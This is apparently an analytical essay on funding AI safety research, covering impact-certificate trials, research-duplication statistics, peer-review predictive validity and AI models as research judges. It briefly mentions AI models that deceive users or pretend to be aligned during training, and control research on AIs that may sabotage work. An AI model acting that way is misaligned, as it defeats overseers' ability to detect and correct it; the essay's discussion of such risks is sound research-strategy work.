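Impact certificates are meant to solve this by bringing in investors. In an example from Manifund, a team needs $5,000, and an investor offers $3,000 for half of the project's certificates, which values them all at $6,000. If a funder later decides that the finished work was worth $10,000 and buys all the certificates, the investor gets $5,000. If the work is useless, the investor gets nothing. Investors therefore have a reason to look for projects that the funder will value, and the funder pays only for success.

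The first trial, in 2023, was for forecasting projects. Investors put $33,220 into 18 of them, and five judges assessed the results about six months later. In *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, Scott Alexander put the projects' total value at between $21,125 and $31,125, and gave the trial four out of ten. Only three projects made money for their investors, one of them because a university teacher had sold his whole project for $300 and the judges valued it at $7,500. The largest investment, $8,000, went to a project the judges didn't particularly want. No one invested in a news site that the judges later valued at $6,000, because its founder wanted a valuation of $20,000.

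One project, a system for funding investigative journalism in India, shows that judging can remain difficult even after the work has started to produce results. Four of the five judges gave it a fairly low value. The fifth, Abramovitch, gave it $50,000, more than twice what the others had given all 18 projects together. Alexander used the median, which was $1,000; the mean would have been at least $10,000. Using the median protects a funder from one eccentric judge, but it also discards the opinion of a judge who has correctly spotted an exceptional project. The work was unfinished, so the judges were still forecasting, and Alexander offered to wait and value it again later.

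Later trials had trouble attracting investors. In a 2024 round for projects that had missed out on ordinary grants, 12 projects received about $50,000 in total. To encourage people to take part, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, and a donor added $5,000 to one volunteer's budget. In another round, the best projects got no money from investors in advance, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. The judges also lost interest; fewer took part each month, and they finished the last evaluations a month late. After three such programs, Manifund had found no case where certificates improved funding decisions.

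The experiments in AI safety have all been small. Manifund offered certificates for essays in an Open Philanthropy contest about the future of AI, but few people entered through its site and none of them won. GiveWiki's *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* describes a more relevant attempt that didn't use certificates. GiveWiki, a website for donors, asked evaluators to grade the past work of 21 AI safety projects. It then credited donors who had supported the best ones early, so that other donors could follow those with the best records.

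GiveWiki recruited ten evaluators, but some of them did not have time. They were supposed to score individual papers, videos and events, but only two of these got more than two scores. GiveWiki instead used the evaluators' overall ratings of each project, which did not account for the project's cost. FAR AI, a research organization, came first with 1,768 points, ahead of AI Safety Events, a group that organizes conferences, with 1,457. One reader was very confused about what to conclude from these results.

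The written comments were more useful than the ranking. One evaluator was excited about a paper on training language models with human preferences but thought OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic might have published something similar anyway. There was also a worry that a paper on code generation had done harm by making AI more capable. Both concerns were about how much a project added, and they were still unresolved after the papers had been published.

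In *What happened to impact markets* (2026), Manifund said its plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out". It explained that few people have the skills of a good early investor, and that the complications weren't worth the trouble at that scale. Manifund still believes in impact markets for larger sums, although it has never made a very large retroactive payment. It had earlier said that funders who would pay for finished work were the hardest party to bring in.

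The trials therefore mostly tested whether enough people wanted to buy, sell and judge certificates, and at that size too few did. The trials offer only a few hints, such as the split over the Indian project, about whether AI safety funders can grade finished research accurately. A simpler and perhaps more practical option is to give regrantors bigger budgets if their earlier grants turn out well, as *Regranting in 2026* recommends. This rewards good predictions without investors or certificates, but somebody still has to decide which grants turned out well.

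### Graded case studies in British universities

The British government already bases part of universities' funding on what their past research achieved. Every several years, the Research Excellence Framework assesses research across the country and uses the results to distribute about £2 billion a year. In the 2021 round, a quarter of each university's score came from its impact outside academia. Universities submitted 6,781 case studies, each a short document explaining, with evidence, how a piece of research had changed something such as a medical treatment or a law. Panels of academics and people from outside universities graded the case studies from unclassified to four stars, based on how many people the change reached and how much it mattered to them.

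This avoids several weaknesses of funders' private grading. The graders didn't choose or carry out the research, they publish their criteria in advance, and most of the case studies are public. The rules also allow for research that takes a long time to have an effect, since case studies in the 2021 round could describe effects from 2013 to 2020 of research dating back to 2000.

But universities choose their best cases to submit. About half of the impact submissions in 2021 earned the top grade, and we can't infer much from that about the typical research project. Sempere's quick review has less of this bias because he started from a list of grants and had to include the failures.

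The process is also expensive. The consultancy Technopolis estimated that the 2021 exercise, including the assessment of publications, cost about £471 million. For the previous round, in 2014, RAND Europe estimated that a single impact case study typically cost around £7,500 to prepare. That is more than a quarter of the average grant in Sempere's review, so writing one for every small grant would make no sense. But a funder that spends $1 billion a year could easily afford to pick ten grants at random each year, so that failed grants were as likely to be chosen as successful ones. It could pay outsiders £7,500 to document each grant and have people who took no part in the original decisions grade the results. The total would be about £75,000 a year plus the graders' time.

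## When a second team on the same problem is waste

People often object to a new team because another team is already working on the same problem. The strength of this objection depends on what the two teams have in common.

### Four kinds of overlap

Two teams may ask the same question and use the same method, as when Program A's four teams built the tests for deception that an established laboratory was about to publish. An extra team is insurance in case the others fail, and it may get the answer sooner. If a team is equally likely to need any length of time from one to three years, then on average one team takes two years and the faster of two takes one year and eight months. Paying for a second team to save four months makes sense only if the answer is urgent.

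Teams can also study the same question with different methods, which is usually the most valuable kind of overlap. To catch a model that deceives its users, one team might monitor the model's written reasoning while another looks for signs of deception in its internal state. If models start to write misleading reasoning, monitoring it will no longer work, but the internal signs may remain. A company can use both methods at once.

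In a deliberate replication, a team repeats someone else's work to find out whether the result is true. Suppose a published claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a replication would succeed 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. A successful replication raises the probability to 89%, and a failed one lowers it to 18%. A second success would raise it only from 89% to 98%, so the first replication is worth the most.

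A team may rediscover something without knowing that others have published it. It then does all the work of original research for a result it could have read about in an afternoon. The rediscovery is some evidence that the earlier finding was right, but this helps nobody until someone notices that the two results match. The team also misses whatever the earlier researchers learned about the method's faults.

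### What a second team adds

Suppose one team has a 20% chance of solving a problem. A second, equally good team working independently matters only in the 80% of cases where the first team fails. It succeeds in a fifth of those, so it raises the chance of at least one success by 16 percentage points, to 36%.

Teams with similar plans tend to succeed or fail together. If p is each team's chance of success and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the second team adds

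p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 8 points.

A correlation of 0.5 could easily arise when two teams share a method. Suppose the method has a one-in-three chance of being any good, and if it is, each team has a 60% chance of getting it to work. Each team then has a 20% chance of success, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one team succeeds can't exceed one in three, however many teams try the method.

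| Number of teams | Chance of at least one success, independent teams | Chance of at least one success, same method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 32% |
| 8 | 83% | 33% |

Beyond the second team, almost all the benefit comes from trying another method.

If the second team had an equally good chance of success on a problem that nobody was studying, it would add 20 points there, compared with 16 on the crowded problem, or 8 if the correlation is 0.5. Joining the crowded problem is better only if that problem is more than 1.25 times as important as the neglected one, or more than 2.5 times as important with the 0.5 correlation. Differences that large are quite plausible in a field where a few agendas may hold most of the value, so a funder can't conclude that a second team is wasteful just because another team is already working on the problem.

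Second teams make the most sense on hard problems. If the first team is 95% likely to succeed, adding an independent second team with an 80% chance of success raises the chance that at least one succeeds by only 4 percentage points. Program A's teams were in roughly this position, because the laboratory had almost finished its tests.

A second team's success can still add protection after the first team has succeeded, if a company can use both teams' safeguards together. The discussion so far has assumed that it adds nothing. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time. If they always fail together, the second safeguard adds no protection.

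Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses of this kind. For each of seven AI safety techniques, they considered which of seven conditions could make it fail. The conditions included a sudden jump in AI abilities and models learning early in training to pretend to be aligned. They judged that training a model on feedback from another AI had the same six weaknesses as using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback had five of the six.

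Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, had much less in common. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to a concept such as honesty and strengthen or weaken them. The only weakness Dung and Mai clearly assigned to both was that a model might behave well in training and dangerously elsewhere. A funder who already supports one of these would probably gain more from adding the other than from supporting two of the feedback methods.

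Dung and Mai called their analysis exploratory. They mostly gave yes-or-no answers, and you can't calculate correlations from those without knowing how likely each condition is. But a panel could likewise ask what would have to be true for two agendas to both fail.

### Finding out who else is working on a problem

A program first has to know what other teams are doing. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, compiled by Arb Research, is a public map of about 70 agendas, covering work from December 2024 to November 2025.

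The team began with its previous year's list and collected more than 3,000 links, mostly to papers and forum posts. A language model did a first sort, and people then reclassified the links by hand. The team also tried having an AI build the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good. According to the review's *Methodology*, work belongs to one agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims, or shared leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are tightly organized, such as Anthropic's work on the circuits inside models. Others are huge and have no leader, such as the everyday tuning of models at AI companies, which Arb Research estimated might occupy more than 500 people. A paper or a person can appear under several agendas, so adding up the entries would count some twice.

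A typical entry briefly summarizes the work and gives a theory of change, which explains how the work is supposed to reduce risk. It also lists researchers, papers, funders and published criticisms, and gives a rough estimate of the number of staff. Many entries note the general approach, the alignment problems the work might help with, and how difficult alignment would have to be for the work to matter. For example, the entry for pragmatic interpretability gives ten names, three papers and posts, and an estimated 30 to 60 full-time staff.

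An agenda's theory of change is probably the most useful part to check for overlap. If two agendas would reduce risk in the same way but take different approaches, both are probably worth having. If the approach is also the same, a funder should ask each team what it would do that the other won't.

The team moved agendas with no public output that year to the bottom of the review, and put those known to be inactive in a "Graveyard". It first contacted people from most of these agendas in case it had missed something. A founder who finds a similar plan in the Graveyard can ask the people who tried it why they stopped. The method may have failed, but they may also have run out of money or taken other jobs.

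*shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* is shallow by design. The team spent about two hours on each of the 70 entries, and its members were not specialists in most of the subjects. They asked 10 friends in the field to review the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew. A reader from AE Studio, which has its own entry, still found that the three outputs listed for the company had real links but made-up titles. The staff estimates are also very rough. In the discussion of the review, Alex Altair corrected the estimate for his own group from "1-10" to two.

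A yearly map also goes out of date quickly. Emergent misalignment was a new agenda in 2025 and had 17 listed outputs by the end of November. Keyword searches can also miss overlap because different communities use different words. For example, some academics write about "steerability" where safety researchers would write "alignment".

More importantly, Arb Research used only public information, so its review would not have included the tests that the established laboratory was about to publish. Program A could have learned of those tests only by asking someone at the laboratory. A program whose mentors work at AI companies is well placed to ask, if the companies let the mentors answer.

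### How concentrated the research is

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to find out whether safety research addresses racism. Of the 2,182 papers that qualified as AI safety, 72% were in three of 19 areas: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training.

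One way to summarize such figures is the effective number of agendas, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four agendas have a quarter of the papers each, the effective number is four. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 1.9.

| Area | Papers | Share | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | 0.122 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% | 0.037 |
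| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | 0.033 |
| Next three areas | 364 | 16.7% | 0.009 |
| Remaining 13 areas | 237 | 10.9% | 0.002 |
| All 19 areas | 2,182 | 100% | 0.204 |

The effective number of areas is 1/0.204, or 4.9, which means the papers are as concentrated as if researchers had spread them evenly over about five areas. Silva also combined the 19 areas into seven broader groups, and the effective number of groups is 4.1.

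The effective number of agendas depends on how finely the research is divided, so a figure of 4.9 doesn't mean that the field has only five agendas or that most of its papers repeat each other. Arb Research divides interpretability into 14 agendas, including sparse autoencoders and the study of how models develop during training, which Timaeus works on. It lists between 3 and 44 outputs for each, and the effective number of these agendas is 8.9. If Silva's 761 interpretability papers were spread across them in the same proportions, the effective number for the whole field would rise from 4.9 to 10.4. Splitting up red-teaming and alignment training would raise it further.

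Broad labels therefore overstate duplication, and very narrow ones understate it. Giving every paper its own label, for example, would produce an effective number of 2,182. Even sensible labels can hide shared weaknesses, as with the feedback methods that Dung and Mai compared. The effective number is more useful for comparing years or cohorts under the same set of labels than for deciding whether a field is too concentrated.

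Silva's figures do show that researchers changed direction together. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, testing and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so the early percentages are unreliable, but the shift is large. It may have been a sensible response to the spread of chatbots or partly a matter of fashion, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

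Conference papers are also an incomplete record of effort. Silva counted only two papers on control, the study of how to get useful work out of an AI system that may be trying to sabotage it. Arb Research, which also counts blog posts and papers never presented at a conference, listed 22 outputs on control in a single year. A founder who relied on Silva's figures might think almost nobody worked on control.

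### Does an insular field repeat known work?

The best-documented complaints about rediscovery concern mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two communities came to study the same language models. Academics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, were publishing analyses of the models' inner workings by 2016. The mechanistic researchers began with image models, where their approach was new, and turned to language models in 2021. Many came from outside the academic field, motivated by worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

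Until mid-2023, these newcomers shared most of their work on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many academics didn't know the other community was growing. Popular introductions for new mechanistic researchers often started their language-model reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022 and left out the earlier academic papers.

Saphra and Wiegreffe give several examples of earlier work that was overlooked. In activation patching, researchers replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input and see how the answer changes. A widely read guide by Neel Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Academics had also worked on sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, since at least 2018. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-founded a workshop on interpreting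 language models, complained in 2023 that a new paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines.

Rediscovery can lead to bad results as well as lost time. One example is probing, which uses simple detectors to read information from a model's internal state. Academics found that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from a trained model's. They then developed better comparisons and simpler probes. A team that reinvents probing without reading this work could mistake a flaw in its experiment for a discovery about the model.

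None of this shows how common rediscovery is or how much time it has wasted. Some of the evidence is social media posts by academics who felt that newcomers had ignored their field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that mechanistic researchers have also argued that their detailed explanations provide deeper insight. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly support this. They acknowledge that the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, went beyond earlier research on individual components, and that mechanistic studies more often tested whether the components actually caused the behavior. Some of the apparent repetition was therefore work on the same question with a better method.

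Safety researchers defend their close-knit way of working mainly because it is fast. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Altair, who was recruiting for his research group, found it much easier to take on people he knew than to vet strangers. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR AI, pointed out that researchers have usually seen the important papers online before the conference.

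These are good reasons not to wait for peer review, but they don't explain why a team wouldn't read papers that came out years earlier. A literature search takes days, while a team may spend months rediscovering a method.

Close contact prevents some duplication, because people who share an office hear about each other's unpublished work, which public maps leave out. But they may not hear about research elsewhere, and people who read the same forum and talk to the same colleagues may also choose the same methods. If they do, their outcomes will be more correlated, so each extra team will add less. Transformer's article argues that insularity has concentrated research in a few small clusters when it should be more varied.

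In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing in academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Someone who believes this is unlikely to look for a precedent in another field.

Navaie proposes that safety researchers publish their materials and the results of attempts to break their claims, so that outsiders can check the claims. This would make rediscoveries easier to spot, but usually only after the team had done the work. To catch some of them earlier, a funder could pay a researcher from a neighboring field to spend a day looking for precedents before the funder approves a new agenda.

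## Whether early judgements predict later value

People who prefer panels and people who prefer counting teams disagree mainly about whether anyone can tell early which agendas will prove valuable. If early scores predict later value, a funder should follow the panel's ranking and give little or nothing to the agendas at the bottom. If they don't, the panel's hours are wasted, and the funder has to back many attempts or wait for results to judge.

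Predictive validity is how well an early score forecasts a later outcome. Disagreement among judges limits it, because a score with reliability R can't correlate with any later outcome at more than √R. A five-judge average with a reliability of 0.56 could therefore have a correlation of at most 0.75.

### What a weak prediction is worth

Even a poor predictor is worth having if a few teams hold most of the value. Suppose the teams' values follow the lognormal distribution used earlier, and the panel's scores have a correlation of r with the logarithm of value. If the funder backs the tenth of proposals with the best scores, their average value, as a multiple of the average for all proposals, is

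10 × Φ(σr − 1.28).

| Correlation between score and log value | Sigma 1 | Sigma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 3.9 | 7.6 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the higher-scored of two teams would be more valuable only about 60% of the time. A founder with a low score could fairly complain that the panel is often wrong, but if sigma is 2, the funder's money would still go two and a half times as far as in a lottery. It would therefore be useful to find out roughly which row of the table AI safety is in.

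### Medical grants and their later citations

The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health. Its committees give each application a percentile score, where a 5 means that only 5% of applications did as well or better. In 2015 two economists compared these scores with the results of 137,215 grants the agency awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers from each grant's first five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents.

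Grants with scores about ten points worse had 19% fewer citations. The gap was still 15% after the economists adjusted for field, year, publication record, experience, earlier grants and institution, to account for the possibility that famous scientists get both better scores and more citations. The reviewers had therefore apparently noticed something in the applications that was not on a CV.

The scores were most informative near the top. Grants scored near 0, the best score, produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants scored near 10. That is a large difference, since the average grant produced only about 0.05 such papers. This result is compatible with the NeurIPS experiments, where committees agreed least about the best papers, because two committees can choose mostly different favorites and each still do somewhat better than chance.

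Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the agency now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a pair made up of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly stood out, and 17% of the grants with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations.

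Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that the agency then choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities. *Research Funding*, which argues for such a lottery, cites two smaller studies of the agency's grants that also found poor prediction, one covering more than 400 renewals and the other 1,492 heart, lung and blood grants.

### How both findings can be true

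The two analyses partly describe the same pattern in different ways. In the reanalysis, each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so ten points meant 96 fewer, about a third of the 291 citations that the average grant in the full data received. But the standard deviation was 574 citations, about six times that difference. The effect would be noticeable to a funder with thousands of grants but would barely help someone choose between two applications.

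The other reason is that both analyses covered only funded grants. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from pilot training. Scores on a screening test correlated at 0.64 with success in training. When the school admitted only the 13% with the best scores, the correlation fell to 0.18. The test was as good as before, but the people who would have failed were no longer in the data.

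The medical grants had been through a similar filter. Of 39,337 applications in 2007 and 2008, the agency funded 17.4%, and 97% of those had scores in the best 30%. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been without the filter:

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where u is the standard deviation of all scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores in the sample. In the reanalysis r was about 0.09 and u was about 5.2, which gives a corrected correlation of roughly 0.4. This is probably too high. It assumes that a percentile point matters as much among poor applications as among excellent ones, and the economists found that scores made much less difference between 20 and 30 than near 0. Still, Fang and colleagues' 1% is a finding about choosing among strong applications, and reviewers may be much better at telling strong ones from weak ones.

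The few badly scored applications that got funded were also unusual. About 15% of the grants went to applications that would have missed out if the agency had followed the scores strictly. Its staff chose these because they judged them better than their scores suggested, and they often negotiated changes before paying. If such projects do well, the scores look less predictive than they were. Lindner and Nakamura had a reason to defend the agency's peer review, since they worked for the part of the agency that runs most of it, but their statistical point is still correct.

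AI safety funders have the same gap in their records. They can see how their grantees did, but they usually have no comparable results for the applicants they turned down.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

One way to avoid this filter is to assign ideas to researchers at random. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, six of them about safety. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Reviewers scored all the ideas before they were assigned. The 43 researchers then carried out one idea each, spending an average of 103 hours, and wrote a short paper on it. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code.

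| Average score out of 10, before and after | Human ideas | AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Before anyone did the work, reviewers clearly preferred the AI's ideas. Afterwards the human ideas were ahead on every measure, although with 43 projects that lead could be chance. The AI model is old, so the comparison between humans and AI is out of date. The evidence that these reviewers predicted poorly has dated less. They preferred the group of ideas that later lost its advantage, and their scores barely predicted which ideas within each group would do well.

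The correlations are very uncertain. With only 19 human ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later scores were also opinions, from four or five reviewers per project, and noise in those scores would make any real correlation look weaker.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the early scores were such poor predictors. People judging an idea often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the project would be worthy of any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was very hard to predict. People judging the finished papers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or lacked a proper comparison. Six AI ideas had also promised studies with native speakers or experts, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic scoring, but Si and colleagues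 found that these six projects didn't explain the drop in scores.

### Judging an agenda from its proposal

Judges are less likely to assume that a method will work if they score importance and the chance of success separately, much as O'Brien and colleagues' survey did. A judge who doubts the plan then has to give it a low score for its chance of success.

A funder should also pay for a small test, where possible, before committing to years of work. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for a typical project before computing costs. Safety researchers would cost several times as much, but even $20,000 would be only 4% of the $500,000 that Hobbhahn would have given a promising junior team for its first year. After the test, the panel could score the agenda again with some evidence about whether the method works.

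Unlike researchers working on a real agenda, those in the study were not allowed to change the core method, however badly it was going. A good research lead would have dropped it. The Timaeus agenda changed a great deal as its founders learned more, so a low score for an early plan might have been accurate for the plan but too low for the team. Judges should therefore look for evidence of how a lead has reacted to a failed experiment, which proposals seldom include.

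MATS tried to test this kind of judgement by having 393 applicants to its summer 2026 program evaluate a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors later ranked 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on the test among the people they wanted, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. But mentors seem to have had access to the test results, which could have influenced their rankings, and the rankings are themselves early judgements. To learn whether the test identifies good research leads, MATS will need to compare the scores with what the applicants have done several years from now.

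### What AI judges can predict

AI models could make panels much cheaper, since a model can read hundreds of proposals in a day. Whether they are good enough depends on what a funder wants them to do. Baig and colleagues tested whether models could predict which safety proposals researchers prefer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had models predict which of two ideas would get better results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models a fixed problem and let them choose the experiments.

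| Ability | Material | Best AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting preferences | 92 pairs of safety proposals | 60% | 77% |
| Predicting results | 45 pairs of ideas about language models | 64% | 49% |
| Choosing experiments | 8 machine learning problems | 2.3 times the human's efficiency | 1, by definition |

**Preferences.** The 60% is Claude Fable 5's score in an August 2026 test of 19 models by Baig and colleagues. It was the only model to beat chance by more than the margin of error, and it needed a lot of reasoning to do so; with little reasoning it scored 48%. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though they and the human judges had been told not to focus on this. When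 Baig and colleagues showed models examples of past judgements, some simply noted which techniques each researcher liked.

A model that scored 77% would only be as good as one more human judge. It would save judges' time but also reproduce their mistakes about which agendas will succeed.

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas from published papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, had done better on a set of tests. They trained it on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, it was correct about half the time. Random guessing would have scored lower than that, because the model had to give the same answer with the ideas in either order.

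Wen and colleagues also asked experts to judge 45 of these pairs. The majority view of five experts was right 49% of the time, and the trained model was right 64% of the time. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. The model was also right on 64% of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which researchers had carried out to get an answer. That is only 21 correct answers, so the result could still be luck.

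Later work suggests that specialised training matters most. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for this task matched or beat leading general-purpose models. Its data came from public leaderboards for language tasks, where success means a higher score, but few safety agendas have a leaderboard.

**Choosing experiments.** In TasteVal, a model or a human expert decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent writes the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt has 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (plausible range 1.2 to 4.4), meaning the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same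 score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months.

These problems have a clear score and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure. They also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' solutions. Many combined or adapted known methods, but none contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' solutions.

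A newer test gave models more freedom. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, forecast the results and rank their own proposals. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three AI models graded the results without knowing which model had proposed each experiment. The graders judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The models' forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but Kanke found no evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was a better choice than the first one it wrote down.

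Models are also still weak at finding the right approach to a problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. An unusual proposal could be better than anything published, but experts who compared proposals and papers blind gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared.

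A funder could reasonably use a model to check whether a proposed experiment is likely to work, or to suggest a cheaper one. None of these tests shows that a model can tell which problems are worth years of a team's time. TasteVal deliberately leaves that question out. Models did worst relative to people on TASTE, where the judges' criteria include importance. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

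### A study that would settle it

Lindner and Nakamura wrote that a proper test would need to choose projects at random from the whole range of scores, carry them out without changes based on the reviews, and judge them by something better than citations. Nobody has done this for AI safety agendas, though a large funder could.

Suppose 120 new research leads apply to a funder. Twelve judges score each agenda privately, and the funder also records each lead's publication history and the scores a few AI models give each agenda. It divides the agendas into four groups of 30 by score. It draws lots to fund 20 from the top group and 12 from each of the others, 56 in all, and gives the results from the lower groups more weight to make up for the smaller share funded. Before scoring, the funder would remove any agendas that could be dangerous to carry out.

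The required sample size depends on how noisy the judges are. Suppose the true correlation between early quality and later value is 0.5, and a single judge's reliability is 0.2. With five judges at each stage, noise would reduce the measured correlation to 0.28, and the funder would need about 100 funded teams for an 80% chance of detecting it. With twelve judges, the correlation would be about 0.38, and 54 teams would be enough. At two hours per proposal, the early scoring would take twelve judges 2,880 hours in total. That is a lot of senior researchers' time, but funding 46 fewer teams at $500,000 each would save $23 million.

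Nobody who works with the teams, including grant officers and later donors, should know the scores. Otherwise a high score could bring a team better advice and more money, and so help cause the success it predicted. The teams should not see the reviews until the study ends, even though they would miss some useful criticism in the meantime.

After three years, and again after six, people who don't work for the funder would write a short account of what each team had achieved, with names removed. A new panel would grade these accounts without knowing the early scores. Some graders would recognize a team anyway, and they should say when they do. The panel would judge how much the results matter, whether they hold up, and whether someone else would have produced them. It should be able to give negative grades to work that did harm.

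The graders should not just check whether each team hit its own targets, because a team that set itself an easy target would look better than a more ambitious one. In Kanke's experiments, four sets of proposals tested the same claim about how prediction errors affect a model, and all four results supported it. Three of the sets had predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and counted as successes, while the fourth had predicted 8 and counted as a failure.

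The funder could also learn from following the 64 teams that lost the draw. Some would find money elsewhere, some would join other organizations, and some of their planned work would appear under other names. Tracking this would show the funder how much its grants had changed, which it can't learn from its grantees alone.

At $500,000 per team, the grants would cost $28 million, or about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give for AI in 2026, and much of that would go to teams it might have funded anyway. A harder objection is that a study begun in 2027 would have its first grades in 2030, which may be too late if transformative AI arrives soon. Another is that only five or six of the 56 teams would be in the top tenth by value, so the study could show whether panels rank agendas better than chance but not whether they can spot an exceptional one. Several funders could gather more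 evidence on this by using the same scoring method and pooling their results.

A quicker version could start now, with AI agents running the first experiment in every proposal, whatever its score, as they did in Kanke's study. Within weeks, a funder would know whether the panel can tell which plans will work, though it would take longer to find out whether the panel can tell which ones matter.

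## Whether targets based on counts multiply small groups

Panels take up senior researchers' time, uptake takes years to appear, and funders rarely grade their old grants, so a busy funder will be tempted to judge training programs by how many teams they start. In the 1970s, the American social psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to manipulate it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to measure. This is now known as Campbell's law. For example, school test scores are a reasonable sign of learning until someone rewards schools for raising them and teachers start drilling pupils for the test.

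If a funder pays a program $50,000 for every team its alumni found, the program can earn more without improving anyone's research. It might encourage four co-founders to form two teams instead of one, or help weak founders whom it would once have told to wait. It also has a reason to steer people away from jobs, since a fellow earns it $50,000 by starting a two-person group but nothing by joining Apollo Research. This can happen without anyone cheating, for example if a manager adds a workshop on founding and drops the one on job interviews.

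A program's incentives depend on exactly what the funder counts. MATS publishes the share of its alumni who have co-founded an active startup. Giving more alumni the title of co-founder would raise that share, but splitting a team would not. Counting only active teams removes the reward for starting one that closes within months, but it gives a program a reason to keep a failing team open.

Catalyze Impact's fundraising target was the share of its new organizations that raise funding. Adding weak teams makes such a target harder to reach, so an incubator that pursued only that target would start too few teams. If it had been paid per team, however, Catalyze Impact would have lost money when two of its founders merged their organizations into Coordinal Research.

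### What an extra team costs

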